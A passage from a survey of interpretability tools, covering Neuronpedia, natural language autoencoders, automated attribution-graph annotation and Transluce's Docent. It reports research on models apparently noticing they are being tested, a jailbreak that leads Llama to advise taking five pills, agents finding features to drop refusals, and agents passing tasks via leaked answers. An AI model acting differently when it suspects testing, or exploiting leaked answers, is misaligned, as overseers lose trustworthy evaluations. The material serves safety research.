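| Request a description | Uses the feature page | Calls the interface or runs the open-source code | On the public page, if the agent worked through the site |
| Steer with a feature | Moves a slider | Sends the feature and a strength | Through a link to the saved chat |
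| Add a steering vector | Enters its values | Uploads it with the user's access key | In the user's account |
| Generate a graph | Types a prompt | Runs one line of Python | Through a link |
| Pin, group and name nodes | Clicks on the graph | Writes them into a graph file and uploads it | Through a link |

An agent can use a link to share a steering result with a researcher. Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a web page that shows the normal model's replies in one column and the steered model's in another. An agent that sends the same request gets both outputs, and if it steers a chat through the Python library, it also gets a link to the result. For example, when the agent reports that a vector makes the model write about dinosaurs, it can attach the link so the researcher can compare the two replies herself.

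The graph file format in Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* has fields for node names, pinned nodes and supernodes. An agent can apparently fill these in so that the researcher starts by reviewing a finished grouping. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a program that does roughly this. It gets a graph and feature activations through Neuronpedia's interface, groups the features, and displays the result on the site.

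Before uploading, the agent can check the file with a validator, which reports errors and missing fields. The validator checks only the format, so a supernode called "Texas" will pass whether or not its features relate to Texas. The fields for the graph's creator, the code that generated it and the pruning settings are optional. No field records who named a node, so unless the agent adds a note to the graph's description, a colleague who opens the link may not know that a machine chose the names.

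It is less clear whether an agent can steer a feature at a single token, as a person can on the graph page. The example request in Neuronpedia's documentation sets a feature and a strength but no token position. An agent that needs to do this can run circuit-tracer itself.

Neuronpedia's documentation describes saved results and links but does not mention live sessions in which a person and an agent watch each other work. Descriptions and votes are public, and Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) warns that they may appear with the contributor's username, so an agent that uses a researcher's access key may publish descriptions under her username. Neuronpedia also stores searches and steering results, but other users need the link to see them. The researcher will probably not come across her agent's steering experiments unless the agent gives her the links.

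The researcher can also send corrections to the agent. The file format treats pinned nodes and supernodes as query parameters, which record the state of a page in its web address. If the researcher removes a feature from a group and copies the new link, the agent can probably read the change from the address. But somebody has to pass the link on, and the agent has to recognize that its earlier steering result used the old group.

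### Skills, tool servers and a local engine

An *agent skill* is a set of written instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular kind of task. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to give agents tools, so they don't have to write code for each service. Neuronpedia's own list of tools includes neither a skill nor a server for this protocol, but contributors can submit skills to its catalogue of interpretability resources, which opened in April 2026.

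Neuronpedia's recent work is designed for researchers who have their own general coding agents write code. In August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, the open-source software that runs the models behind Neuronpedia (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*). He expects people to use it through their agents and suggests adding a short instruction to the prompt telling the agent to use the library. The agent can then work on the researcher's own hardware without the website's limits, such as 240 steering requests per hour. But the researcher cannot review those results on a Neuronpedia page unless the agent uploads them.

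In a community project described by Lin and colleagues, a user asks Claude Code or Codex to replicate a named interpretability paper on a small model and then submit the results to a public code repository, where people can review them. Neuronpedia plans to add such replications to its catalogue. The site's maintainers are more cautious about contributions to their own projects. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) ask contributors not to paste a task into an agent and submit whatever it produces, and to use AI "as a copilot, not the director".

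### Asking a model to read the activations

A person or an agent using a feature page has to work out what a single feature means and then how it relates to their question. Several groups have tried a more direct method, in which a second language model reads the activations and describes their content in words.

An *activation oracle* is a model that answers free-form questions about another model's activations. A researcher could give it the activations from a conversation and ask, "What is the user's job?" Its developers train it on questions whose answers they already know, for example because the job appears in the instructions at the start of the conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) credits Karvonen and colleagues with the name and with finding that the oracle answers better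 if it first learns to reconstruct the text that produced the activations.

The weak point of this design is that it needs known answers. Nobody has verified answers about what a model intends but doesn't say, so an oracle's answers to such questions depend on how well it generalises from easier ones. The researcher also can't see what an oracle's answer is based on, so she has to test it in some other way.

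A *Predictive Concept Decoder* adds a step that the researcher can inspect. It reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts, and a decoder then answers the question from this list. If the decoder answers that the user is a nurse and the list contains concepts for night shifts and patient care, the answer has a reasonable basis. If the only relevant concept is "woman", the answer is probably based on a stereotype. An activation oracle could give the same answer for the same reason, but the researcher would not be able to tell.

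The list provides only partial provenance for an answer, because it shows what information the decoder had but not which concepts it used. The concepts also need descriptions, and wrong descriptions can mislead the researcher, as they can on a feature page.

*Natural language autoencoders* don't need known answers. They consist of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation again. The training rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild $h$ accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this with the fraction of variance explained:

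$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training doesn't work from scratch, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the explanations captured about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to between 0.6 and 0.8.

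An explanation with a high score can still contain false sentences, because the reconstructor can use any text that helps it rebuild the activation. A sentence about the wrong king may help nearly as much as one about the right king if both belong to the same dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations sometimes made false claims like this about the text, but usually got the theme right. Claims that recurred on several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend reading for repeated themes.

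The reconstructor also lets a researcher test an explanation by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two activations, and added it to the model's own activation at the end of the first line:

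$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

With a large enough strength $\alpha$, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd. Monitor also turns typed words into an intervention, but its user types a search query, whereas here the researcher corrects the explanation itself.

The explanations have been most useful as a source of leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The faulty data is much better evidence than the explanations, but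 the researchers might not have looked for it without them. Agents can follow such leads too. In a test where agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, those with natural language autoencoders did better than those without, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

Other uses are harder to check. The explanations sometimes indicate that a model suspects it is being tested when it hasn't said so. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* puts the rate at 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Nobody can compare this figure with what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the rate changes as it should. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote test material to be more realistic.

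Neuronpedia has hosted natural language autoencoders since May 2026, at first for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. A person can chat with the model and select a token to read its explanation, or edit the model's reply, for example from "cat" to "dog", and read the explanation for the new word. An agent can request the same explanations through the API, but the default limit is 120 requests per hour with up to 16 tokens each. At that rate, explaining every token in a 100,000-token transcript would take more than two days, so the agent has to choose which tokens to examine, and the researcher should ask how it chose them.

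Lin and Chanin also tried giving the verbalizer a sparse-autoencoder feature instead of an activation. It wrote passable descriptions of some features, though they call the experiment unscientific and don't know why it works. They then used the verbalizer to score existing descriptions by measuring how close each one is in meaning to the verbalizer's own. This can expose a clearly wrong description, but two language models can make the same mistake, so readers still have to check a high-scoring description against the passages on which the feature was active.

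## Language models that annotate and question attribution graphs

An experienced analyst takes about two hours to read the attribution graph of a single prompt. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites this estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives a range of one to two hours. The work is mainly grouping features into supernodes and naming them. At two hours each, a thousand graphs would take one person about a year, working full-time.

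Since November 2025, researchers have published several systems that automate much of this work. They have tested most of them on the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a useful test case because people have already worked out by hand how models get from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

### How a program decides which features belong together

The cheapest evidence is the wording of the features' descriptions. Patel and colleagues have GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature from five passages on which it was highly active and from the output tokens it raises or lowers most. GPT-5 mini then forms supernodes in three phases:

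1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups, and leaves out features that seem irrelevant.
2. It gets the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing group, to no group or, rarely, to a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing in this prompt, drops irrelevant groups and moves misplaced features.

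In each phase GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens, so it can adjust the groups to the question. On the Dallas prompt, it might group features for the surrounding southern states together but keep Texas separate. One feature in this graph responds to "capital" in the financial sense, and the instructions require a separate group for such unrelated meanings. They also require separate supernodes for features that represent a concept, such as "Texas", and features that make the model more likely to output it, such as "say Texas".

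The whole process costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with 585. Like Monitor's linter, it doesn't account for how the features affect each other. GPT-5 mini doesn't receive a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or the edges of the graph.

*Probe prompting* collects new evidence about each feature by running the model on a few test prompts. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) first have a language model list the main concepts in the original prompt. For each concept, the language model writes a short sentence of similar form, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" or "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records how active every feature is on every token of these probes, which usually number four or five.

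The probes help with features that are ambiguous on the original prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph is active on "is", so it might just respond to that word. On the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", and its activation is by far the highest on a "the" directly before "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore name it "Say (capital)".

They summarise each feature's behaviour on the probes in a short list of numbers, its *activation signature*. One number is how often the feature peaks on the same token. Another is sparsity, which they compute on each probe from the feature's highest activation $p$ and its mean activation $m$:

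$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{p - m}{p}.$$

A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 1 has a sparsity of 0.9, so it is active mostly in one place. If the mean were 6, the sparsity would be 0.4 and the activity would be spread over the sentence. Fixed rules then turn the signature into one of four roles. The program tries the rules in this order and stops at the first match:

| Role | Main rule | Example of a name |
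|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one token only, in at least 80% of probes | Texas |
| Say | In layer 7 or later, peaks almost always on words such as "is" and "the" | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | (capital) related |
| Concept | Peaks on several related content words | Hopper, for a feature active on "Edward", "Hopper" and "painting" |

To name a "say" feature, the program searches for a content word up to seven tokens away, looking ahead from "is" and back from "of". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo kept 1,182 influential features, and the rules placed 458 of them in eight supernodes: "Dallas", "Texas", "Austin", "state", "capital", "Say (Texas)", "Say (capital)" and "Say (Austin)".

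The resulting name can differ from a feature's ordinary description. Neuronpedia described one feature in this graph as "AssemblyCulture", while probe prompting named it "(texas) related". The feature was most active on a Texas government document that mentions Texas and Austin.

A third system, ADAG, groups features by their measured effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built it at Transluce and Stanford and applied it to the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Monitor uses. They argue that the passages that activate a neuron can mislead, because readers tend to look only at the words near the marked token. In a test on random neurons, the eight preceding tokens explained activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended more on words further back.

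ADAG instead gives each neuron an *attribution profile*, which consists of two lists. For a neuron with activation $m$, the first list estimates how much each input token $x_i$ contributed to the activation. The second is the attribution measure that Monitor also uses, computed for the score $z_j$ of each likely next token:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial m}.$$

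On the Dallas prompt, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and raise the score of "Austin". Two neurons belong together if both of their lists are similar. Let $a$ be the cosine similarity of their input lists and $b$ that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on the prompt is the harmonic mean

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b},$$

or zero if both are zero. If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$, the result is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6. If one neuron raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, $b$ is zero and so is $s$, even if both respond to exactly the same words. ADAG averages $s$ over all the prompts on which both neurons appear. It then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as a network and splits it where the connections are weak.

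As Arora and colleagues intended, their rule rarely groups together neurons with entirely opposite effects on the output. When they used it to divide the neurons from a set of state-capital prompts into 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had such effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method. A researcher who steers a group containing neurons with opposite effects may see little change and wrongly conclude that the group doesn't matter.

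ADAG describes each group with a method adapted from Choi and colleagues, in which an explainer describes the group's average profile and a simulator scores the descriptions. ADAG runs this once for the inputs and once for the outputs, because understanding a group that responds to "Dallas" and promotes "Austin" requires both descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 then combines the two into a short label.

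### Agreement with people

Patel and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's supernodes with the ones people had made for 15 graphs on Neuronpedia. They used two tests, and in both, a language model first writes a single description of a supernode. In the feature test, a language model reads this description and tries to pick which of ten features belongs to the supernode. In the text test, it tries to pick the five passages out of ten on which the supernode's features are active.

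| Supernodes | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | |

On the text test, GPT-5 mini and the human annotators perform about equally. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored slightly higher, at 72.0% against 70.9%.

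The feature test overstates GPT-5 mini's advantage. The test matches features by their descriptions, which GPT-5 mini also used to form its groups. A person may have grouped two features for a reason not in their descriptions, such as their position in the graph. The nine wrong options come from ungrouped features. People grouped only a few dozen features, so some of the leftovers are probably relevant to the prompt and easy to confuse with the right answer. When GPT-5 mini has sorted the whole graph, the leftovers are mostly features it found irrelevant, which makes the right answer easier to spot.

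Both tests measure whether a group is coherent enough to recognise from its description, not whether GPT-5 mini grouped the same features as a person did. The side-by-side examples look similar, though. On "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", both versions have a supernode for basketball. On the French version of this prompt, GPT-5 mini also found a group that promotes football, which the human version lacks.

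Arora and colleagues made a narrower comparison, keeping the groups fixed and varying only the descriptions. An expert and the language models described the same evidence for eight supernodes that people had already chosen for the Dallas prompt. For the inputs, both sets of descriptions scored about 0.78 on average. For the outputs, the language models scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The models had 20 attempts at each description, and another language model did the scoring, which gave an advantage to descriptions that suit a language model.

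A group can also be coherent without explaining the computation. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two paths, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems to see if these paths would appear. Most of the supernodes had names such as "digit 1/4" and "plus sign". Only 12 of 1,885 had names that described a step in the arithmetic, according to a language model that sorted the names. Yet on 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test, so a researcher who relied on the scores would think the annotation had gone well.

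The pipeline did much better when the expected answer was a single concept. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries, and looked for a supernode that named the intermediate state or country. They found one in 97 cases. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini missed the relevant features, and in the third the pruned graph didn't contain any.

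GPT-5 mini might infer Texas from the mention of Dallas in the prompt. Its instructions require it to take group names from the descriptions, not the prompt, but nobody can be sure that it complies. A simple check would be to give it the graph from one prompt with the text of another.

Descriptions also work less well for grouping neurons than for grouping transcoder features. On the same 100 prompts, GPT-5 mini put 60% of the features into supernodes but only 22% of the neurons. For the Burlington prompt, it found Vermont among the features but not among the neurons. ADAG's profiles may suit neurons better because they don't require each neuron to have a clear meaning, but no experiment has compared the two methods directly.

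### Evidence from changing the model

Patel and colleagues tested whether supernodes such as "Texas" do what their names imply by steering the intermediate groups in their capitals prompts. Setting a group to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the correct answer more likely. Both effects occurred on prompts the model originally answered correctly and on prompts it got wrong.

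Arora and colleagues tested ADAG's groups on the Dallas prompt, where Llama originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. They set one group of neurons at a time to zero:

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

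The first result is good evidence because it is specific. Without the group for capitals, the model still gets to the state but not to its capital. The third result is also in the predicted direction, but the change is small. When Arora and colleagues removed each of the other groups alone, most had little effect on the top answers.

In the largest set of tests, Birardi and Paulo tried to replace one answer with another, and found that a fall in the probability of the right answer would be much weaker evidence. For example, to turn a question about Indianapolis into one about Saint Paul, they suppressed the supernodes for Indiana, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the model named Minnesota's capital. The attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed, but they let attention change in these tests so the model could respond as it normally would.

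They ran 44,596 such interventions on Gemma-2-2B. (The workshop abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596.) For the state capitals, suppressing random features removed the original answer in 83% of cases, nearly as often as suppressing the right supernodes (93%). For the other three subjects, random features removed it more often. It takes very little to stop the model from saying "Indianapolis", but getting it to say "Saint Paul" requires features that carry the right information.

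Each subject has three kinds of supernode, for the input, the intermediate step and the answer. In the capitals prompts these are the city, the state and the capital. Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of them for each pair, and adjusted the strength of the amplification when the standard setting failed. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model named the new answer:

| Subject | All supernodes, standard strength | Best fixed combination, standard strength | Best combination for each pair | Random features | Most influential features |
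|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books with a given character | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies with a given product | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures for the best combination are somewhat inflated because a pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations worked, while the random features had three draws and the most influential features had one set. Both baselines also included the search for a better strength. But even a single fixed combination did far better than random features on states, books and products. (An appendix gives the random rate for states as 4.6%, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The evidence for painters is weak because the comparison with the most influential features covers only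 56 pairs, and the difference could be due to chance.

The subjects differ widely partly because amplifying the input supernodes disturbs the answer. Features for a fictional character, for example, represent what the model reads, not what it should say. When Birardi and Paulo left out the input supernodes, success on books rose from about 6% to 67%. The standard strength of 20 was also often too high, as most successful swaps had a strength near 2.4 or 6.9.

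Some supernodes contain features that don't match their labels. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the "company" features seemed to represent the product, so the model answered "Rift", a headset, instead of the founder, Palmer Luckey. Painters are difficult for other reasons. "Claude" could refer to many people besides Monet, the supernode for the painter overlaps with the one for his first name, and 17% of the nodes in these graphs were error nodes, which the method can't explain. In swaps between states, the model rarely switched to the capitals of Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, probably because these cities were unlikely answers even before the swap.

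The definition of success is also lenient, because a swap counts if any substantial word of the new answer appears in the next few tokens. One swap from Seurat to Monet counted as a success although the probability of "Claude" never rose above about 6% and the model still gave "Georges" a much higher probability.

Neuronpedia has a human-made version of the Dallas graph, with about 20 features in five supernodes, so Birardi and Paulo could compare the effects of their automatic supernodes with those of the human ones. They took questions about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to "Austin". The automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. When they kept the human selection of features but shuffled the names of the supernodes, they succeeded for none.

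The human groups needed an average of four amplified features per attempt, compared with 97 for the automatic groups. This suggests that the human annotator picked out the features that mattered most, while the program collected many that contributed little. Still, the comparison involves only one target, and the features to suppress always came from the automatic pipeline.

In an earlier version of this experiment, Birardi and Paulo sorted the 200 most influential features in the Dallas graph by the pipeline's labels and tried the same seven combinations. They succeeded for 82% of the states, compared with 2% when they amplified all 200 features together. They consider only the second test a fair control, because the first uses the labels. But the difference suggests that the labels are useful mainly for deciding which features to leave out.

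### A jailbreak with misleading labels

Arora and colleagues also used ADAG on a question that nobody had answered by hand. It concerned a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training should prevent. In the prompt, a user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and says there is no time to check which one to take. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce had found the prompt automatically and written 150 variants, with rates of harmful advice ranging from 0% to 88.5% across the variants.

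ADAG traced the neurons active on these variants and sorted them into 20 groups. Arora and colleagues then set each group to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, generated 50 replies, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide which replies were harmful. Without any change, 28% were. (Chowdhury and colleagues had measured 5.5% with a different judge, so the changes are more informative than the rates themselves.)

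| Label of the group | Harmful replies when set to zero | Harmful replies when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

A plausible interpretation of the first two groups is that the word "pills" activates 13 neurons that steer the model towards caution, and "ridiculous" activates 23 that work against this. The changes also made some replies incoherent (21% with the first group off, compared with 5% normally), but far too few to explain the effect.

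The labels of the last two groups suggest the opposite of their measured effects. Switching off "medication safety deflection" stopped the harmful replies completely, while switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Prompts that relied more on the "deflection" group did tend to produce less harmful advice, as its label suggests, but such a correlation doesn't establish what the group does on any given prompt. The group could, for instance, be active because the prompt is about medication, and help the model answer at all. Arora and colleagues suspect something similar of the group about reminders, which seems to be responsible for following instructions in general.

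Without the steering results, a researcher would have had no reason to doubt these labels. They are short and relevant to the prompt, and they fit a natural explanation of the jailbreak.

### Choosing which graphs a person should read

Because annotation is this cheap, researchers can look for interesting graphs without knowing in advance which prompts will produce them. The workshop abstract *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes a trial in which a judge model screened 200 annotated graphs of Wikipedia sentences. The full paper of the same title, by Patel and colleagues, extends the trial to 1,000 graphs.

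They first removed uninteresting prompts. A sentence stayed in only if Gemma-2-2B predicted the next word correctly, with a probability of at most 80%, and the word wasn't something like "the". GPT-5 mini annotated the graphs, and GPT-5.4 rated each one from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- a hidden intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas prompt
- several possible answers that the model works on in parallel
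- concepts that go beyond the words of the prompt
- a route to the answer that a knowledgeable person would not expect
- any other structure worth a researcher's attention

GPT-5.4 had to justify every rating in a sentence that named the supernodes responsible, so a person could check its reasons quickly. The ratings narrowed the 1,000 graphs to 10 for manual review, two of which Patel and colleagues found interesting. Annotating all the graphs with GPT-5.4 would have cost around $50, or about five cents each, while a person would have needed at least 1,000 hours.

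One of the two graphs is for the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". Many of the active features are about rivers, although the sentence doesn't mention water. When Patel and colleagues let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that it was already planning to name a river. The river features could also be active just because the model associates "North Fork" with rivers, since many rivers have one. Suppressing these features and checking whether the model still predicts "Fork" would be a first step towards distinguishing the two explanations.

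The other sentence is about a film that "won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continues with "Animated". The graph has separate supernodes for animation, documentaries and other award categories, so the model seems to represent several possible categories at once.

Two out of ten is a high enough rate to be worth a person's time, but we can infer little from it about the 990 graphs that nobody reviewed. The judge model receives the supernode names and a sample of the descriptions, so it can't detect anything the annotation missed. On the addition problems, GPT-5 mini labelled the digits but not the arithmetic, and a judge model would probably have rated those graphs uninteresting. Reviewing a few dozen rejected graphs at random would help researchers estimate roughly how much they are missing.

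### Asking a question about a graph

Researchers often have a specific question and don't need a complete map. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that answer questions such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" The agents call tools and follow the graph's edges from feature to feature over several steps. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher might ask whether the model uses the state to find the capital. An agent could start at "Austin", look at the features that contribute most to it, and follow these back until it reached Texas or ran out of strong connections.

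The agents need no special training. For each kind of task they get a skill and suitable tools, such as one for steering transcoder features. Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks:

- **Spurious features.** A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. The agents have to detect when a probe relies on something irrelevant. A probe for people's professions, for example, might really be responding to gender.
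- **Hidden knowledge.** Taboo is a party game in which players hint at a word without saying it. The agents have to find out what a model trained to keep such a secret knows.
- **Jailbreaking.** The agents look for features to change so that the model drops its refusals.

Tan and colleagues compared Circuit Oracle on each task with methods designed for that task that don't use the attribution graph. They conclude that it matches or exceeds them on all three tasks. Even matching them would be useful, because researchers could use one system for several tasks instead of building a new method for each.

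Anyone can check whether the secret word is right and whether the jailbreak makes the model comply. These checks provide stronger evidence than the coherence of a supernode, but they test the agents' answer, not their account of how the model works. Capable agents might guess a secret word from a few suggestive feature descriptions without following any edges. One could measure how much the edges help by giving the same agents the same features with the edges removed or scrambled.

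### What the researcher receives and can change

| System | What the researcher receives | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini's annotations | Named supernodes, with a description of every feature | The pruning threshold and the written instructions |
| Probe prompting | Named supernodes on a Neuronpedia graph, with the rule behind each assignment | The list of concepts, the thresholds, the words it may not use as names, and the groups |
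| ADAG | A graph of labelled groups, with separate descriptions of their inputs and outputs | The number of groups and the pruning threshold |
| Circuit Oracle | An answer to her question | The question, the skill and its tools |

Probe prompting gives the researcher the most control over the criterion. She can approve or reject the proposed concepts before the program measures anything. If she later finds a strange assignment, she can look up the number that caused it. For example, a feature named "(capital) related" might have a sparsity of 0.44, just below the cutoff of 0.45. Moving any of the main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so few are this close to a boundary.

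The rules are rigid, though, so someone has to notice when they don't fit. The first version produced no valid supernodes for a French prompt about the opposite of "small", because the probes were in English and the list of function words included no French. The results improved with French probes, French function words and some manual corrections. The four roles are also a simplification. When Birardi and Paulo used a statistical method to choose the number of categories, the result was ten or more.

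With GPT-5 mini, the researcher can state her criterion in plain English, such as keeping neighbouring states separate. This is easier than adjusting a threshold, but she can't trace an assignment to a rule, and a second run may change groups she was happy with. ADAG's main setting, the number of groups, is harder to choose well. Arora and colleagues set it by hand, to 64 for the capitals and 20 for the pills.

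Neuronpedia's display can also make an automatic grouping look better than it is. The site scores a graph by how much of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the grouped features. The automatic version of the Dallas graph scores 0.53 and the human version 0.30. But the score depends almost entirely on which features are in the graph, so moving a feature from the "Texas" group to the "capital" group hardly changes the score, whether the move is a correction or a mistake.

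## Docent's first design: search, clustering and a chat that sharpens the question

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, but researchers who test AI agents must make sense of hundreds of long runs. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang et al., 2025) estimates that running each task in a 100-task benchmark ten times produces millions of tokens of output. Most evaluations reduce this output to a success rate, which can hide undeserved failures as well as undeserved successes, such as when an agent passes a task because someone left the answer in a file.

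Transluce released Docent as a technical preview in March 2025. In this first version, users worked in a web interface with built-in assistants that summarised, searched and sorted transcripts.

### Summaries, search, clustering and re-runs

Docent summarises the agent's main steps in each transcript and points out where the agent made a mistake, did something unexpected or made important progress. Clicking on part of the summary opens the matching passage, so the user can quickly check the summary against the transcript. The user can also ask questions in a chat window, where the language model has access to the task's correct solution, if there is one. This should help the model recognise mistakes that look reasonable.

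The user searches many transcripts at once by typing a query in plain language. She can ask for runs where the agent needed the internet and couldn't connect, or whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to its task. A language model reads the transcripts to answer, so it can find the same behaviour in runs that share hardly any words.

Clustering groups the search results into categories. Docent first writes a short text on how each transcript matches the search. A large language model proposes categories for these texts, and a smaller one assigns each text to a category. Docent then adjusts the categories to reduce overlaps and gaps. The categories depend on the search, so a user can group the same failed runs by why the agent got stuck and then by which program it lacked. Monitor's linter also groups short texts, but it measures their similarity the same way whatever the user wants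 to know.

The user can also edit a transcript and rerun the agent from the edited point, because Docent saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine (the simulated computer it works on) during each run. If she thinks the agent failed because it overlooked a file, she can go back to just before the mistake, add a hint and compare the two runs. Like steering in Monitor, this lets her test an explanation instead of only judging whether it sounds right. But an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice, so she should also repeat the run from the same snapshot without the hint.

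### Missing programs in InterCode

Meng and colleagues tried Docent on InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag exercises in which an agent must use basic computer-security skills to find a hidden string of text called the flag. OpenAI's GPT-4o made five attempts at each of 79 tasks and succeeded in 68.6% of them.

The researchers first asked Docent to cluster the reasons the agent got stuck. Many of the results involved missing programs, so they clustered again to find which programs the agent had tried to use. They then installed eight command-line programs and six Python libraries, and gave the agent internet access. The solve rate rose to 78%, about 37 more successes in 395 attempts. Chance could move each solve rate by two or three points, so the improvement is probably real.

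In its short summary, Transluce attributes the result to the missing packages alone, but internet access may explain part of it. One task required the agent to download and run a program, which it couldn't do with the internet off. Once the internet was on, it solved the task reliably. Researchers often use tasks like these to assess how dangerous a model might be in a cyberattack, so an evaluation that understates a model's performance by nine points could mislead them.

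After the repair, GPT-4o still failed all five attempts at 11 tasks. Meng and colleagues investigated these by hand and concluded that four were broken. In one, the agent had found the right flag, but the answer key was wrong. Another asked who owned an internet address, but the owner had changed since the task was written. The other two required the agent to look at images, which its software could not show it. Leaving out these four tasks would raise the solve rate to about 82%.

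For the other seven tasks, they edited transcripts to find out how close the agent was to a solution:

| Task | Where the agent went wrong | What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a list of bytes | Read 063 and 070 as decimal numbers | Suggested considering other encodings | Solved |
| Decrypt a message | Didn't find a useful form of the equation | Asked it to rewrite the formula | Solved |
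| Search a disk image | Found a suspicious file but looked no further | Hinted at the unused space near the file | Solved |
| Search a PowerPoint file | Ignored a file called "hidden" | Pointed to the file | Solved |
| Undo three layers of encryption | Wrote code that relied on variables from earlier steps | Corrected its code three times | Solved |
| Reverse-engineer a script | Failed in a long chain of steps | Helped with problems in its setup | Not solved |
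| Break a classical cipher | Didn't apply the standard technique correctly | Hinted at the technique | Not solved |

The decryption task shows how small a hint can be enough. The agent had numbers $e$, $N$ and $C$, and had to find the message $M$ from

$$C = M^e \bmod N .$$

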